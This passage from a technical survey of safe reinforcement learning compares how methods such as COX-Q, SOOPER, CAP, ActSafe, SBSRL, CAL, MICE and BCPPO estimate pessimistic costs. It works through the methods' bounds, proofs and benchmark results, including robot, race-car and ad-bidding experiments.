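COX-Q explores using an optimistic lower bound on cost, as ORAC does, but restricts the exploration steps. When the predicted cost exceeds the limit, it adjusts the direction of exploration so that a step doesn't raise the optimistic cost estimate. It also shortens steps that would push the predicted mean cost over the limit. This check has no margin for uncertainty, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes accurate cost estimates. If the critics are wrong, as they often are early in training, the check doesn't effectively control the cost of exploration.

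In the running tasks, test costs soon fell to nearly zero, and training costs stayed near or below the limit. The main text gives this limit as 5 per episode, but the appendix gives it as 25. Ablations in these tasks showed that optimistic exploration raised training costs and that COX-Q's restrictions kept them within the limit. In navigation, the restrictions made little difference. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost and the robot exceeded the limit of 10, though training and test costs eventually fell below it. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, not the exploration method, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

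COX-Q was also tested in three simulated driving scenarios, with one training run per method. The cost limit was deliberately close to zero, equivalent to about 2 unsafe events in 2,000 test episodes. In testing, COX-Q had 103 collisions and off-road incidents when overtaking, 14 at an intersection and 21 at a T-junction. During training, it had at most about half as many unsafe events as a version that used ORAC's exploration. An older method without quantile critics had even fewer unsafe events in training, but more collisions in the tests.

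According to Li and colleagues, COX-Q's major limitation is the reliability of its epistemic uncertainty. All the critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, so their updates are highly correlated, much as in the shared-target ensembles that Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed.

### Adding noise to the cost critic

Posterior sampling is another way to represent ignorance. The variant in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* adds random noise to every update of a critic's parameters, so that they keep moving among values that fit the data instead of settling on one. Under ideal conditions, these values are samples from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible parameters given the data. Keswani and colleagues train only their reward critics this way. They train their single cost critic with a standard optimiser, without the added noise.

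Keswani and colleagues made this choice after trying the noise on the cost critic in three running tasks. Training became less stable. In one task the agent failed to stay safe late in training, and in another the cost estimates oscillated more and converged more slowly. They think the noise disrupts the precise updates needed to learn the upper quantiles. That seems plausible, but they support it only with training curves and don't compare the predicted tails with the true ones. They also report that their noise departs from exact posterior sampling, so a more faithful version might behave differently.

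With a cost limit of 25, the final algorithm kept its average cost below the limit in all ten Safety Gymnasium tasks and had the lowest average cost in seven, including one tie. Average costs don't show whether the agent controlled the tail of the cost distribution. Only the reward critics form an ensemble, so the method doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty about costs. Keswani and colleagues partly compensate for errors in the cost critic by adjusting the Lagrange multiplier according to the measured costs of recent episodes, but the policy still relies on the critic's predicted tail to determine which actions to avoid.

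## Penalties for uncertainty in a learned model of the environment

Most of the critics described so far learn from targets that contain their own predictions, so an error in the estimate for one state spreads to others. Model-based methods instead train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and every training target is a state the robot reached. To estimate a policy's cost, they run the policy inside the model and add up the costs.

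When the learned model predicts positions and speeds, a pessimistic cost estimate has to convert the uncertainty in those predictions into a margin on cost, because the budget limits cost. This conversion makes the margins very large.

### How a wrong next state becomes a wrong cost

Suppose the robot is passing a pillar, and the model predicts a position 2 cm further from the pillar than the robot will actually reach. The error matters only because the discounted future cost is higher from the true position. If that cost is 1.5 from the true position and 1.0 from the predicted one, the model's estimate is too low by 0.5γ.

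To find the error over a whole episode, imagine a series of mixed episodes. In the first, the real environment determines every step. In the second, the model determines the first step and the real environment the rest. In the third, the model determines two steps, and so on until it determines all of them. Neighbouring episodes differ in a single prediction, so the differences between neighbours add up to the total error:

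true cost − predicted cost = sum over t of γᵗ⁺¹·E[V(true next state) − V(predicted next state)]

V is the true discounted cost from a state onwards, and E is the average over the states the policy visits in the model. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) prove a bound of this kind in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Because the states come from the model, an algorithm can add up the terms in simulation if it has an upper limit on each one. Adding that limit to the cost of every simulated step gives a total at least as high as the true cost.

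But V is unknown, and with γ = 0.99 it could be between 0 and 100. So if the model understates the probability of some event by one percentage point, the term for that step could be as large as 0.99. An error of this size at every step could put the total off by 99. To keep the total error below the robot's discounted budget of 2.5, the probabilities must be right to within about 0.025 percentage points.

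For problems with few states, Ma and colleagues calculate a valid penalty from visit counts. With 10 states, 4 actions and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the penalty is about 314/√n per step after n visits to a state-action pair. The robot's budget allows an average cost of 0.025 per step, and the penalty falls to that level after about 158 million visits. When the agent knew the transitions and had to learn only the costs, 45,000 visits were enough. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be so high that no policy satisfies the constraint.

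### The penalty SOOPER needs

Wendl and colleagues extend this approach to continuous states in an algorithm called SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). Their theory makes four assumptions:

- The environment adds independent Gaussian noise, with a fixed standard deviation σ, to every next state.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants.
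- Each component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm below a known limit B.
- The agent starts with a safe prior policy, which meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the outset. From every state, it must also cost no more than the best safe policy.

The third assumption applies SafeOpt's assumption about its cost function to the dynamics. Under it, a Gaussian process can provide a prediction μₙ and an uncertainty σₙ that satisfy the all-time calibration condition. The paper's bound on lost reward includes the Lipschitz constants for the reward and dynamics, but the safety penalty includes no Lipschitz constants.

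The pessimistic cost value is the highest expected cost of the prior policy under any dynamics within β·σₙ of the prediction. Finding that worst case would require a search over infinitely many functions. SOOPER instead simulates the predicted dynamics and replaces the cost of each step with

c(s, a) + λ·‖σₙ(s, a)‖

where ‖σₙ‖ combines the uncertainties of all the state's components into one number (the square root of the sum of their squares). The proof that this gives an upper bound requires

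λ = C·[γ/(1 − γ)]·(1 + √m)·β/σ

for a state with m components. C is the largest cost of a step, or the kernel's largest value if that is higher. C·γ/(1 − γ) is the most that the future could cost, and the rest of the formula converts the model's uncertainty into a prediction error measured in units of noise.

More noise makes the penalty smaller because the true and predicted distributions of the next position overlap more. Suppose the true and predicted positions are 0.01 apart. With a noise of 0.1, the two distributions overlap almost completely, so the robot will end up in much the same places either way. With a noise of 0.001, they hardly overlap, and the proof has to allow for a future cost of 0 in one case and 100 in the other. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a very predictable robot. The argument could use smoothness instead of noise. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*,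 Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that this would let them weaken the Gaussian assumption, but the amount of data needed would then grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

With γ = 0.99, C = 1, ten state components, β = 2 and a noise of 0.1, λ is 99 × 4.16 × 2 / 0.1, or about 8,240. An uncertainty of 0.001, a hundredth of the noise, then adds 8.2 to the cost of every step, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. The discounted total of the penalties is 824, which makes the bound correct but useless, because the true discounted cost can't exceed 100 and the budget is 2.5.

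The penalties total less than 2.5 only if the average uncertainty is below 0.000003. Reaching that level by repeatedly measuring a single state-action pair would take about 11 billion measurements. Nearby measurements also reduce the uncertainty, because the kernel connects them. But β = 2 is optimistic, since the valid β was above 10 in the earlier SafeOpt example.

Some of this excess comes from loose bounds in the proof. The calibration condition limits the prediction error to β·‖σₙ‖, so the factor of 4.16 is unnecessary, and calculating the overlap of the two Gaussians more exactly reduces λ by another factor of about 2.5. With both changes, λ is roughly 790, and an uncertainty of 0.001 still adds 79 to the discounted total, more than thirty times the budget.

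Uncertainty about the cost function adds a much smaller penalty than uncertainty about where the robot will be. If the agent also has to learn the cost of each step, the extension by Wendl and colleagues adds β times the uncertainty of the predicted cost. With β = 2, an uncertainty of 0.001 adds 0.002 per step.

### When SOOPER hands over to the prior policy

SOOPER uses pessimism more narrowly than most methods do, to estimate the cost the robot would incur if it took one proposed action and then followed the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It adds this estimate, discounted to the start of the episode, to the cost so far. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the robot switches to the prior policy.

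Suppose the robot has accumulated a discounted cost of 1.2 after 50 steps, and the pessimistic estimate for its next action is 1.8. Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the total is 1.2 + 0.605 × 1.8 = 2.29, and the robot may take the action. If the estimate were 2.4, the total would be 2.65, and the prior policy would take over. According to Theorem 1, this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

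The agent improves its own policy inside the model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the check would trigger, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid switching to the prior policy when it can earn more with its own. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from those states reduce later penalties. This bonus depends on the same σₙ that determines when the agent must switch.

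The proof seems to have a gap unrelated to calibration. Suppose the model is perfect, and a proposed action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Following the prior policy from there would bring the expected total to 3.8 in the bad state and 1.0 in the good one. The average is 2.4, which is under the budget of 2.5, so the action passes the check. If the robot lands in the bad state, it switches to the prior policy and its expected total is 3.8. If it lands in the good state, it may take further risks until its expected total is just under 2.5. The average over both states can then be about 3.15, which is over the budget.

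The proof does not account for this because, for the switch to the prior policy, it uses the average over all next states, including those in which the robot would not have switched. The same thing can happen at the start of an episode if some floor layouts are harder than others. The excess is small when a single step changes the expected total only slightly, as it probably does for a robot driving smoothly on open floor, but a skid into a pillar could change the expected total much more.

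The prior policy also has to be very good at avoiding cost. If it incurs more cost than the best safe policy in some states, Wendl and colleagues say that SOOPER may never find the best safe policy. SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those that let it safely return to the prior policy.

### Replacing the Gaussian process with networks

In the experiments, SOOPER's model is an ensemble of neural networks and σₙ is the standard deviation of their predictions, so several parts of the safety argument no longer apply.

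As with neural cost critics, nobody can calculate β, so the experimenters have to choose λ. Wendl and colleagues varied it on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a marked range. Raising λ made the agent meet the constraint more consistently and reduced its reward, though not by much. That trade-off is sensible, but finding a good λ this way requires watching for violations, as with β in SafeOpt.

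The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. They avoid the shared-target problem of cost critics, but they still share their data and usually their architecture. Suppose every network predicts that the robot will roll past a hidden step on which it would actually get stuck. The simulated robot continues over open floor, where the networks also agree, so the penalties stay small for the rest of the episode. This could not happen with a calibrated model, because its uncertainty would have to be large where the prediction is wrong. An ensemble has no such guarantee, and a single mistake is enough to make the estimated total far too low.

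Even a calibrated model wouldn't fully restore the guarantee. SOOPER trains a neural critic to predict the penalised cost from short simulated runs instead of calculating it exactly, and this critic can make the same errors as any other cost critic. The proof also relies on the set of plausible models never expanding, so that a prior policy that was safe under all of them at the start remains safe. Retraining the networks can break this condition because their predictions can move outside the earlier range.

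Wendl and colleagues say they found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable. Their evidence is that the agents were safe and performed well. They don't report how often the true next state fell within the stated uncertainty.

### SOOPER's results in simulation and on a race car

The main simulated experiments covered five tasks: the cart and pole, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a navigation task from Safety Gym and a race car. Each began with a prior policy trained in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment's, for example in pole length or motor strength. The experimenters ran every method with five random seeds and recorded the largest cost at any point during training. SOOPER's largest cost stayed within the limit in all five tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

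These are good results for safety during learning, which few deep methods achieve, but they don't test the theorem very closely. Each recorded cost is an undiscounted average over 128 episodes, while the theorem concerns discounted cost. The theorem also applies to whole training runs, of which there were only 25. Even if all 25 were safe, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence).

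It is also unclear how much of the safety came from the uncertainty penalty and how much from the cautious prior policy. In another test, Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's actions, up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The prior policies had never encountered such disturbances, and the noise didn't have the additive Gaussian form the theory assumes. SOOPER still met the constraints in every task, which they attribute to sufficiently conservative prior policies. They also combined SOOPER's check with a different learning algorithm. The agent learned more slowly and performed worse but remained safe, so the check and the fallback seem to matter more for safety than how the agent learns.

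The hardware trial used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. Its cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, plus a charge for leaving the arena, so a gentle touch counted for much less than a crash. Starting from a prior policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward while keeping its cost within the limit throughout training, over five seeds. The car also improved without exceeding the limit when the prior policy was instead trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. Success on a fast physical system with sensor and motor delays is stronger evidence than another simulation, but five runs can't rule out an appreciable failure rate.

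### Adjusting the penalty after each episode

CAP (Conservative and Adaptive Penalty), the algorithm that Ma and colleagues built on their bound, gives up the proved penalty and adjusts a smaller one during training. In problems with few states the penalty is κ/√n, and after each episode

κ ← κ + α·(observed cost − budget)

where α is a learning rate and κ can't fall below zero. With α = 0.01, an episode with 35 collisions against a budget of 25 raises κ by 0.1, and an episode with 15 lowers it by 0.1. For robots with continuous states, a heuristic measure of the model's uncertainty replaces 1/√n.

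This at least ties the size of the penalty to the observed cost. If the ensemble's disagreement is consistently ten times too small, violations will occur and κ will rise to compensate. But κ rises only after the violations, and in complex tasks the observed cost comes from a single episode, so it also depends on chance.

The rule also has no information about places the robot hasn't been. If the robot drives safely on familiar floor for many episodes, κ falls towards zero. When it then reaches an unfamiliar corridor, the penalty is at its smallest, even if the networks disagree strongly there.

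In small grid worlds, CAP had no violations during training. On continuous and image-based tasks, Ma and colleagues report that it had fewer violations than earlier methods and needed much less data to learn a good policy. The proof that every policy during training is safe applies only to the version with few states and the full penalty.

### Planning against several models at once

A penalty treats every step as if the model were wrong in the most harmful direction. An alternative is to simulate the policy in each of several complete models that fit the data. The errors in any one of these models form a consistent pattern, so they are less likely to all be in the most harmful direction, and the highest cost among the models is usually lower than the penalised estimate.

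LAMBDA, an image-based method from 2022, samples models from an approximate Bayesian posterior and uses their highest predicted cost as an upper bound on the true cost. The bound is valid if at least one sampled model predicts a cost at least as high as the true one, but this isn't guaranteed because the models can share an error.

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, has a version with a proof and a version for large problems. In the first, a Gaussian process defines the set of plausible dynamics, and the agent considers only policies that are safe under all of them. It first explores using the safe policies that lead to the most uncertain states, which gradually enlarges the set of policies that pass this test, and only then pursues reward. The proof guarantees safety in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ. It also gives a number of exploratory episodes after which the agent's policy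 will be nearly optimal, but that number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length.

The practical version replaces the set of plausible dynamics with the members of a neural ensemble. The proof requires the set to contain the true dynamics, but a handful of trained networks will almost never include an exact match. As and colleagues call this version a heuristic application of their theory and say that ensuring safety with an untrained neural model is impractical without prior knowledge. Their agents therefore collect data for 200,000 steps before safety counts, which for the robot in the running example would be 200 episodes of unrestricted collisions.

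With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring on two small swing-up tasks, whereas a version that ignored the model's uncertainty was unsafe. With neural networks and camera images, ActSafe had far lower costs than LAMBDA on Safety Gym tasks and earned slightly less reward. In three harder tasks where the agent receives a reward only at the goal, ActSafe broke the constraint once. That is a low rate of violations, but a safe-exploration guarantee is supposed to cover all of training, including the 200,000 steps.

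Vignola and colleagues, one of whom was lead author on both LAMBDA and ActSafe, write that the original theoretical guarantees no longer hold for these methods because of their heuristics. With their own algorithm, SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), they try to make the proof apply to a finite number of models. SBSRL draws M random functions from a Gaussian process before learning starts. As data arrive, it cuts off any part of a function that leaves the current confidence band. It accepts a policy only if the policy's cost under each of the M functions is below the budget by a fixed margin.

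The proof requires at least one function to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, with the margin covering the remaining difference. If M is large enough, this happens with high probability. The required number is at least

ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−m·(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where m is again the number of state components, B the norm limit, and φ(ζ) a term that grows as ζ shrinks. With ten components and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 443 functions for B = 1 and about 1.5 billion for B = 2, even if φ is zero. It is not zero, because ζ has to be tiny. For a robot with a budget of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps and a noise of 0.1, ζ must be less than a millionth.

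Vignola and colleagues concede that the theorem can require a large number of functions, M, but report that far fewer are enough in practice. On the two swing-up tasks, SBSRL met the constraint in every episode, while a version that used only the average prediction violated it. This supports planning against several models, but M was smaller than the theorem requires, so the result doesn't follow from the theorem.

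The paper's own race-car trial replaced the random functions with a neural ensemble first trained on recorded drives. The car kept its cost within the limit in all three runs and improved on its initial policy, while a version that used the critics' mean estimate had higher costs. The paper's guarantee covers only Gaussian processes. With the ensemble, safety depends on at least one of a few networks being pessimistic enough about the policy the car is about to use.

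## Pessimistic costs inside the Lagrange multiplier update

Many deep methods have no learned model to test a policy in. They enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on cost that the algorithm adjusts during training. The algorithm uses cost estimates both to improve the policy and to set λ, and a wrong estimate harms each step differently.

### Two updates that take turns

The first update holds λ fixed and changes the policy to increase

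estimated reward − λ × estimated cost

The second holds the policy fixed and changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(cost − d))

where η is a small step size. *CSPO* (2026) calls this alternation the canonical first-order approach to constrained problems.

Suppose the robot can take a short route, which earns a reward of 30 with 27 collisions, or a long one, which earns 24 with 21 collisions. At λ = 0.5 the short route scores 16.5 and the long one 13.5, so the robot takes the short route and exceeds the budget of 25 collisions by 2. With η = 0.01, each update then raises λ by 0.02. Once λ passes 1, the long route scores higher, collisions drop below the budget, and λ starts to fall again. The best policy within the budget takes the short route two thirds of the time, which averages 25 collisions.

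An error that shifts both routes' costs equally does not change the policy update, but the whole error enters the multiplier update, which compares the cost with the budget.

Updating the multiplier in small steps is a compromise, because minimising its objective exactly would make it jump between extremes. For a fixed policy with cost c and budget d, the objective is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ, so the exact minimiser is zero when the cost is under the budget and as large as possible when it is over. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this switching happens even when the cost estimate is exact, and that the multiplier can lag behind the policy when cost estimates are delayed.

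### Choosing low estimates makes them too low

The opening section's example had two equally costly actions, and picking the lower estimate gave an underestimate. The argument is general. Let a* be the action with the lowest true cost. The lowest of all the estimates can't be higher than the estimate for a*, and if the noise averages zero, the estimate for a* is right on average. So

E[min over a of (Q(s, a) + noise)] ≤ min over a of Q(s, a)

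Wu, Tang and colleagues (*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) and Gao and colleagues both explain cost underestimation with this inequality from a 1993 analysis by Thrun and Schwartz.

The gap widens with the noise and the number of alternatives. With ten equally costly actions and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 too low. The gap should also widen with λ. At λ = 0 the cost estimates don't influence the choice of action, so the choice doesn't favor actions with low estimates. At a high λ the estimates dominate the choice, so the underestimation is likely to be worst when the algorithm puts the most weight on reducing cost.

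Bellman backups then add up the bias. Suppose selection lowers the next state's estimate by 0.025 at every step. Each target includes the bias already in the next estimate and adds its own, so with γ = 0.99 the total underestimate approaches 0.025 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or about 2.5, which is the robot's entire discounted budget.

### When λ moves the wrong way

In the ensemble example, the upper bound computed from five critics was 22.8 collisions for a route whose true cost was 27. The algorithm would raise λ by 0.02 per update if it used the true cost, but it lowers λ by 0.022 because it uses the bound. If λ starts at 1, it reaches zero after 46 updates, and from then on cost has no effect on the policy update. With the true cost, λ would have risen to 1.92 by then.

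The multiplier starts to rise again only when the bound exceeds 25. If the error stays at 4.2, the true cost is above 29.2 by then. The process tends to settle where the estimated cost equals the budget, so the true cost exceeds the budget by the amount of the underestimate. An estimate that is 4.2 too high would leave the robot at 20.8 collisions, which is safe but gives up reward.

A k above 3.54 would have moved λ in the right direction, but the bound reaches the true cost only at k = 4.95.

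### Setting the multiplier from measured costs

An algorithm can avoid this error by using measured costs in the multiplier update. BCPPO, by Hou and colleagues, compares the budget with the average cost of the steps the robot has just taken. If the robot averages 27 collisions per episode, λ goes up, whatever the critics predict.

This feedback corrects the average only after the robot has exceeded the budget. In the two-route example, λ needs 25 updates to climb from 0.5 to 1, and each requires at least one new episode on a route that breaks the limit. Some algorithms use a PID controller, which also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. The benchmark paper *CRAX* (2026) describes this as a more responsive version of the standard method. The controller can raise λ before the budget is reached if the cost is climbing, but it still responds to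 collisions that have already happened.

λ is also a single number for the whole floor. Suppose the critic misses a thin pillar and gives the same cost to passing close to it and to keeping clear. Raising λ from 1 to 10 penalises both actions equally, so the robot goes on clipping the pillar and becomes more cautious everywhere else until the average comes down. (CAP's adaptive penalty, described in the previous section, reacts to observed costs in the same delayed way.)

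Off-policy algorithms have a reason to use the critic instead. They learn from stored steps, most of which come from earlier policies, so the recorded costs don't describe the current policy. Reusing old data greatly reduces the driving needed, which makes training safer, but the critic's error can then enter both updates.

### CAL: an upper bound in both updates

Wu and colleagues first measured the problem in SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic. During training on two example tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes at a time and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The estimates were far too low, and the policies satisfied the constraint poorly.

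Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), replaces the cost estimate with the mean of several critics plus k standard deviations. It uses this upper bound in both the policy and multiplier updates. The critics differ only in their initial weights and train on the same data, but each computes its training targets from its own estimates, which avoids the shared pessimistic targets that Ghasemipour and colleagues warned about. In the first demonstration, with k = 2, Wu and colleagues report that the average bound was above the average measured cost. They describe the bound as an approximate upper bound on the true value "with high confidence", but comparing averages doesn't show how often it held for individual state–action pairs.

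The second ingredient is the augmented Lagrangian, an older optimisation technique that adds a squared penalty to the policy objective. In effect, the policy update no longer uses λ itself but

max(0, λ + w·(upper bound − d))

where w is a constant, 10 in most tasks. With λ = 1 and the robot's discounted budget of 2.5, a bound of 2.6 doubles the weight on cost immediately, and a bound of 2.45 halves it. The policy no longer has to wait for λ to catch up. Wu and colleagues prove that if w is large enough, the combined speed at which the policy and multiplier change falls steadily near a local optimum, so training should oscillate less.

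The proof concerns the upper bound and doesn't establish that the true cost lies below it. A fast response to a wrong bound can also be worse than a slow one. In discounted terms, the misjudged route has a bound of 2.28 and a true cost of 2.7. The formula gives 1 − 2.2, which the maximum raises to 0, so the cost term drops out of the policy update at once instead of after 46 steps.

Wu and colleagues expect the two ingredients to reinforce each other. If the policy stays near one optimum, the new data come from that area, the critics agree more, the margin shrinks, and the robot can move closer to the real limit. They tested this with k = 0.5 and six random seeds on Hopper, where a one-legged robot must keep below a speed limit, and PointButton2, where a robot must press buttons among obstacles. Costs oscillated much less than with the upper bound alone, and training produced far fewer violations,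 even compared with a much larger k. The critics' disagreement decayed towards zero, and the bound approached the measured cost. The match with measured cost matters more, since critics can agree and still share an error.

However, in one of the two tasks, PointButton2, the margin did not keep the bound above the measured cost early in training, when the critics were least reliable. A footnote attributes this to the rarity of costs in that task, which makes their values harder to learn.

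### Benchmarks and a month of advertising auctions

In ablations, a larger k generally lowered costs, but too large a k limited reward. Setting k = 0 caused significantly more violations, and on two navigation tasks the agent still broke the limit at the end of training. Without the squared penalty, performance oscillated severely, and too large a w slowed the improvement in reward.

Wu and colleagues report that, across the benchmark tasks, CAL clearly outperformed three other off-policy methods, including WCSAC and SAC-Lag with a PID controller, when data were limited. Its rewards were comparable to those of the best on-policy methods, which trained on 5 million steps. None of those on-policy methods met the constraint in every task. CAL made 20 training updates per step in most tasks, more than its competitors' default. Giving the off-policy competitors more updates on two tasks improved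 their rewards but not their constraint satisfaction, so the extra computation doesn't seem to explain the safety results.

The real-world test ran on an advertising platform, where a policy bid for ad slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The policy had to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target for return on investment. The platform generated 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, so an unsafe one would stay in use for days.

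In the third and fourth weeks, CAL's payments were 208.65 and 226.37 on a normalised scale, against 59.47 and 95.80 for the best competitor. Its violation rates were also the lowest, at 18.15% and 17.26%, compared with 20.88% and 19.50%. CAL therefore improved payments greatly but safety only modestly. A violation rate above one in six would be hard to accept in a robot, although some of the advertisers' targets may have been impossible for any policy to meet.

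### What k = 0.5 says about "high confidence"

Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 in every benchmark task except a pushing task, where they used 0.8. They don't derive either value. The ablation and the exception suggest that they chose k based on its results.

If the true cost were normally distributed with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, it would lie below the bound with probability 98% at k = 2, but only 69% at k = 0.5. The running tasks used four critics, and the largest of four numbers is always at least 0.58 standard deviations above their mean. So at k = 0.5, at least one critic predicts a cost above the "upper bound" unless all four agree exactly.

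Tuning k by performance also lowers confidence in the bound. A bound well above the true cost makes the robot give up reward, so the best-scoring k tends to be the smallest one that keeps the average cost within the limit. At that k, the bound is close to the true cost on average, which leaves little margin when the critics are wrong. A good k also compensates for everything else in training, including shared errors, the bias from minimisation, delays in λ, and the difference between discounted and raw cost. There is no reason to expect the same value to work on a different floor, and the pushing task already needed a different one.

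The setting k = 0.5 is still defensible, because CAL controlled costs in simulation better than the alternatives did, and the ablation is good evidence that some pessimism was necessary. But k here is a tuning parameter, like a learning rate, and choosing its value requires running agents and counting their violations.

### Remembering where the collisions were

Gao and colleagues raise the cost estimates near places where the robot has already been in trouble. Their method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state it finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes an extra, intrinsic cost:

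√(sum over the 10 neighbours of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001))

This is about 0.95 if all ten neighbours are at distance 0.1, and 0.1 if they are all at distance 1. After normalisation, the algorithm multiplies the intrinsic cost by a weight and adds the result to the critic's training target. The estimates therefore rise much more near remembered collisions than elsewhere.

The algorithm raises the weight when the critic's estimate is below the discounted cost of trajectories sampled under the current policy, and lowers it when the estimate is above that cost. This is an advantage over a fixed k, because an error shared by every critic would still show up in the comparison. But the formula multiplies the weight by γⁿ at the nth update, so the intrinsic cost eventually vanishes. If the formula is applied as written with γ = 0.99, an underestimate at the 500th update raises the weight by less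 than 1% as much as the same underestimate at the start. The accompanying proof that the critic converges to the correct values requires this decay and covers only lookup tables in which every entry is updated infinitely often.

A second theorem bounds the cost after a policy update by the budget minus the expected intrinsic cost, plus a term for the change in policy. At the paper's settings, that term is about 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage in any state. The same factor made the bound for conservative safety critics vacuous. The proof also uses the old policy's exact cost values, so it doesn't cover the critic errors that the method is supposed to correct.

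The experiments are more persuasive. They covered four navigation and four running tasks, with a cost budget of 25, six seeds and 10 million training steps. Gao and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than earlier methods at similar reward, and none during training in the running tasks. The critic's error approached zero when checked against 1,000 fresh episodes. MICE was also more accurate than taking the higher of two critics' estimates, which reduced but did not eliminate underestimation in two navigation tasks.

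In one ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Performance got worse, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. Adding a larger number to the cost estimates doesn't reliably make the agent safer, so it matters where the algorithm adds it.

MICE's memory contains only collisions that have happened, so the intrinsic cost is close to its minimum in a corridor far from any stored state. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, which helps if the recordings include relevant accidents.

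### BCPPO and its single coefficient

BCPPO sets λ from measured cost, so disagreement between the critics affects only the policy update, where it acts as an extra penalty. Hou and colleagues say that this penalty does not guarantee safety or bound the error.

The option-pricing formula behind the penalty models the critics' predictions as a normal distribution and computes the expected excess above a reference level, which is the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Because the reference level moves with the mean, the mean cancels out, leaving only the standard deviation times a constant. The method's settings are a confidence level of 0.95, a shift of 0.15 that moves the reference level further into the tail, and a weight of 0.15. The first two give a constant of 0.01446, and multiplying it by the weight gives the 0.002 mentioned earlier. Any other settings with the same product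 of constant and weight give the same policy update.

The names of the settings can therefore mislead. Doubling the shift to 0.30 makes the penalty about a third smaller, even though 0.30 sounds more cautious because it refers to rarer outcomes.

λ multiplies the whole cost part of the policy update, including the penalty, so disagreement has no effect when λ is zero. The table shows how often λ was positive. Costs are averages per step, and PPO-Lagrangian is a standard method that limits only the mean cost.

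| Task | Cost limit | BCPPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian cost | BCPPO updates with λ above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.65 | 0.123 | 1.461 | 18.4% |
| Press a button | 0.65 | 0.152 | 0.997 | 7.6% |
| Push a box | 0.65 | 0.098 | 0.435 | 17.0% |
| Hopper | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.089 | 27.9% |
| Ant | 3.4 | 0.117 | 0.480 | 0.1% |

BCPPO's average cost was within the limit in all five tasks, but the penalty was active in only 14.2% of updates overall. On Ant, a four-legged running task, the penalty was almost never active, so it can't explain the low cost there. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this. They didn't retune the competing methods for the paper's artificial cost, which combines a small charge for large actions with an occasional spike.

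The full comparison covered 175 training runs with seven methods. No competitor had both a higher average reward and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task, with CVaR measured as the highest cost in 20 test episodes. BCPPO's reward could still be much lower than a competitor's. On Hopper, its reward was 773, compared with 3,498 for PPO-Lagrangian, which exceeded the cost limit.

Without the penalty, CVaR in shorter runs fell from 0.414 to 0.356 on the button task and rose from 0.515 to 0.550 on the pushing task, where reward also rose from 0.15 to 0.80. The CVaR differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, but the reward difference is not. Hou and colleagues describe their coefficient as a shared default and report that other values improved both reward and CVaR on the pushing task.

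They also checked whether disagreement tracks the critics' errors, using 15 trained policies and 300 test episodes. The average rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.10, so in these tests disagreement was almost no guide to how wrong the critics were. It was a fair sign of missing data, however. When they retrained the critics without the 20% of steps with the largest sensor readings, disagreement identified such steps in new episodes with a score of 0.753, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they instead removed the same amount of data at random, the score was 0.585.

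## Measuring whether the upper bounds hold in large state spaces

Hou and colleagues measured whether critics disagree more when their errors are larger. Checking an upper bound requires a further test, because a margin can be largest where the errors are largest and still be too small everywhere. With a fixed policy and a good simulator, this test is easy to describe but takes a lot of computation.

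### Comparing a bound with repeated runs

The tester collects, say, 1,000 states from episodes that the critics didn't train on. In each state the policy picks an action, and the critics give an upper bound on its expected discounted cost. The tester runs the simulation many times from that state, taking that action first and following the policy afterwards, and averages the discounted costs. The bound holds if it is at least as high as the true expected cost, which the average approximates.

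Using new episodes matters. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested learned models of a walking robot and found that the ratio of error to stated uncertainty over 100 steps was about 35% lower on training episodes than on held-out ones.

Comparing each state's bound with the cost of a single run would give the wrong answer. Suppose a route costs 0 in nine runs out of ten and 30 in the tenth, so its expected cost is 3. A bound of 1 is much too low, but 90% of single runs cost less than that.

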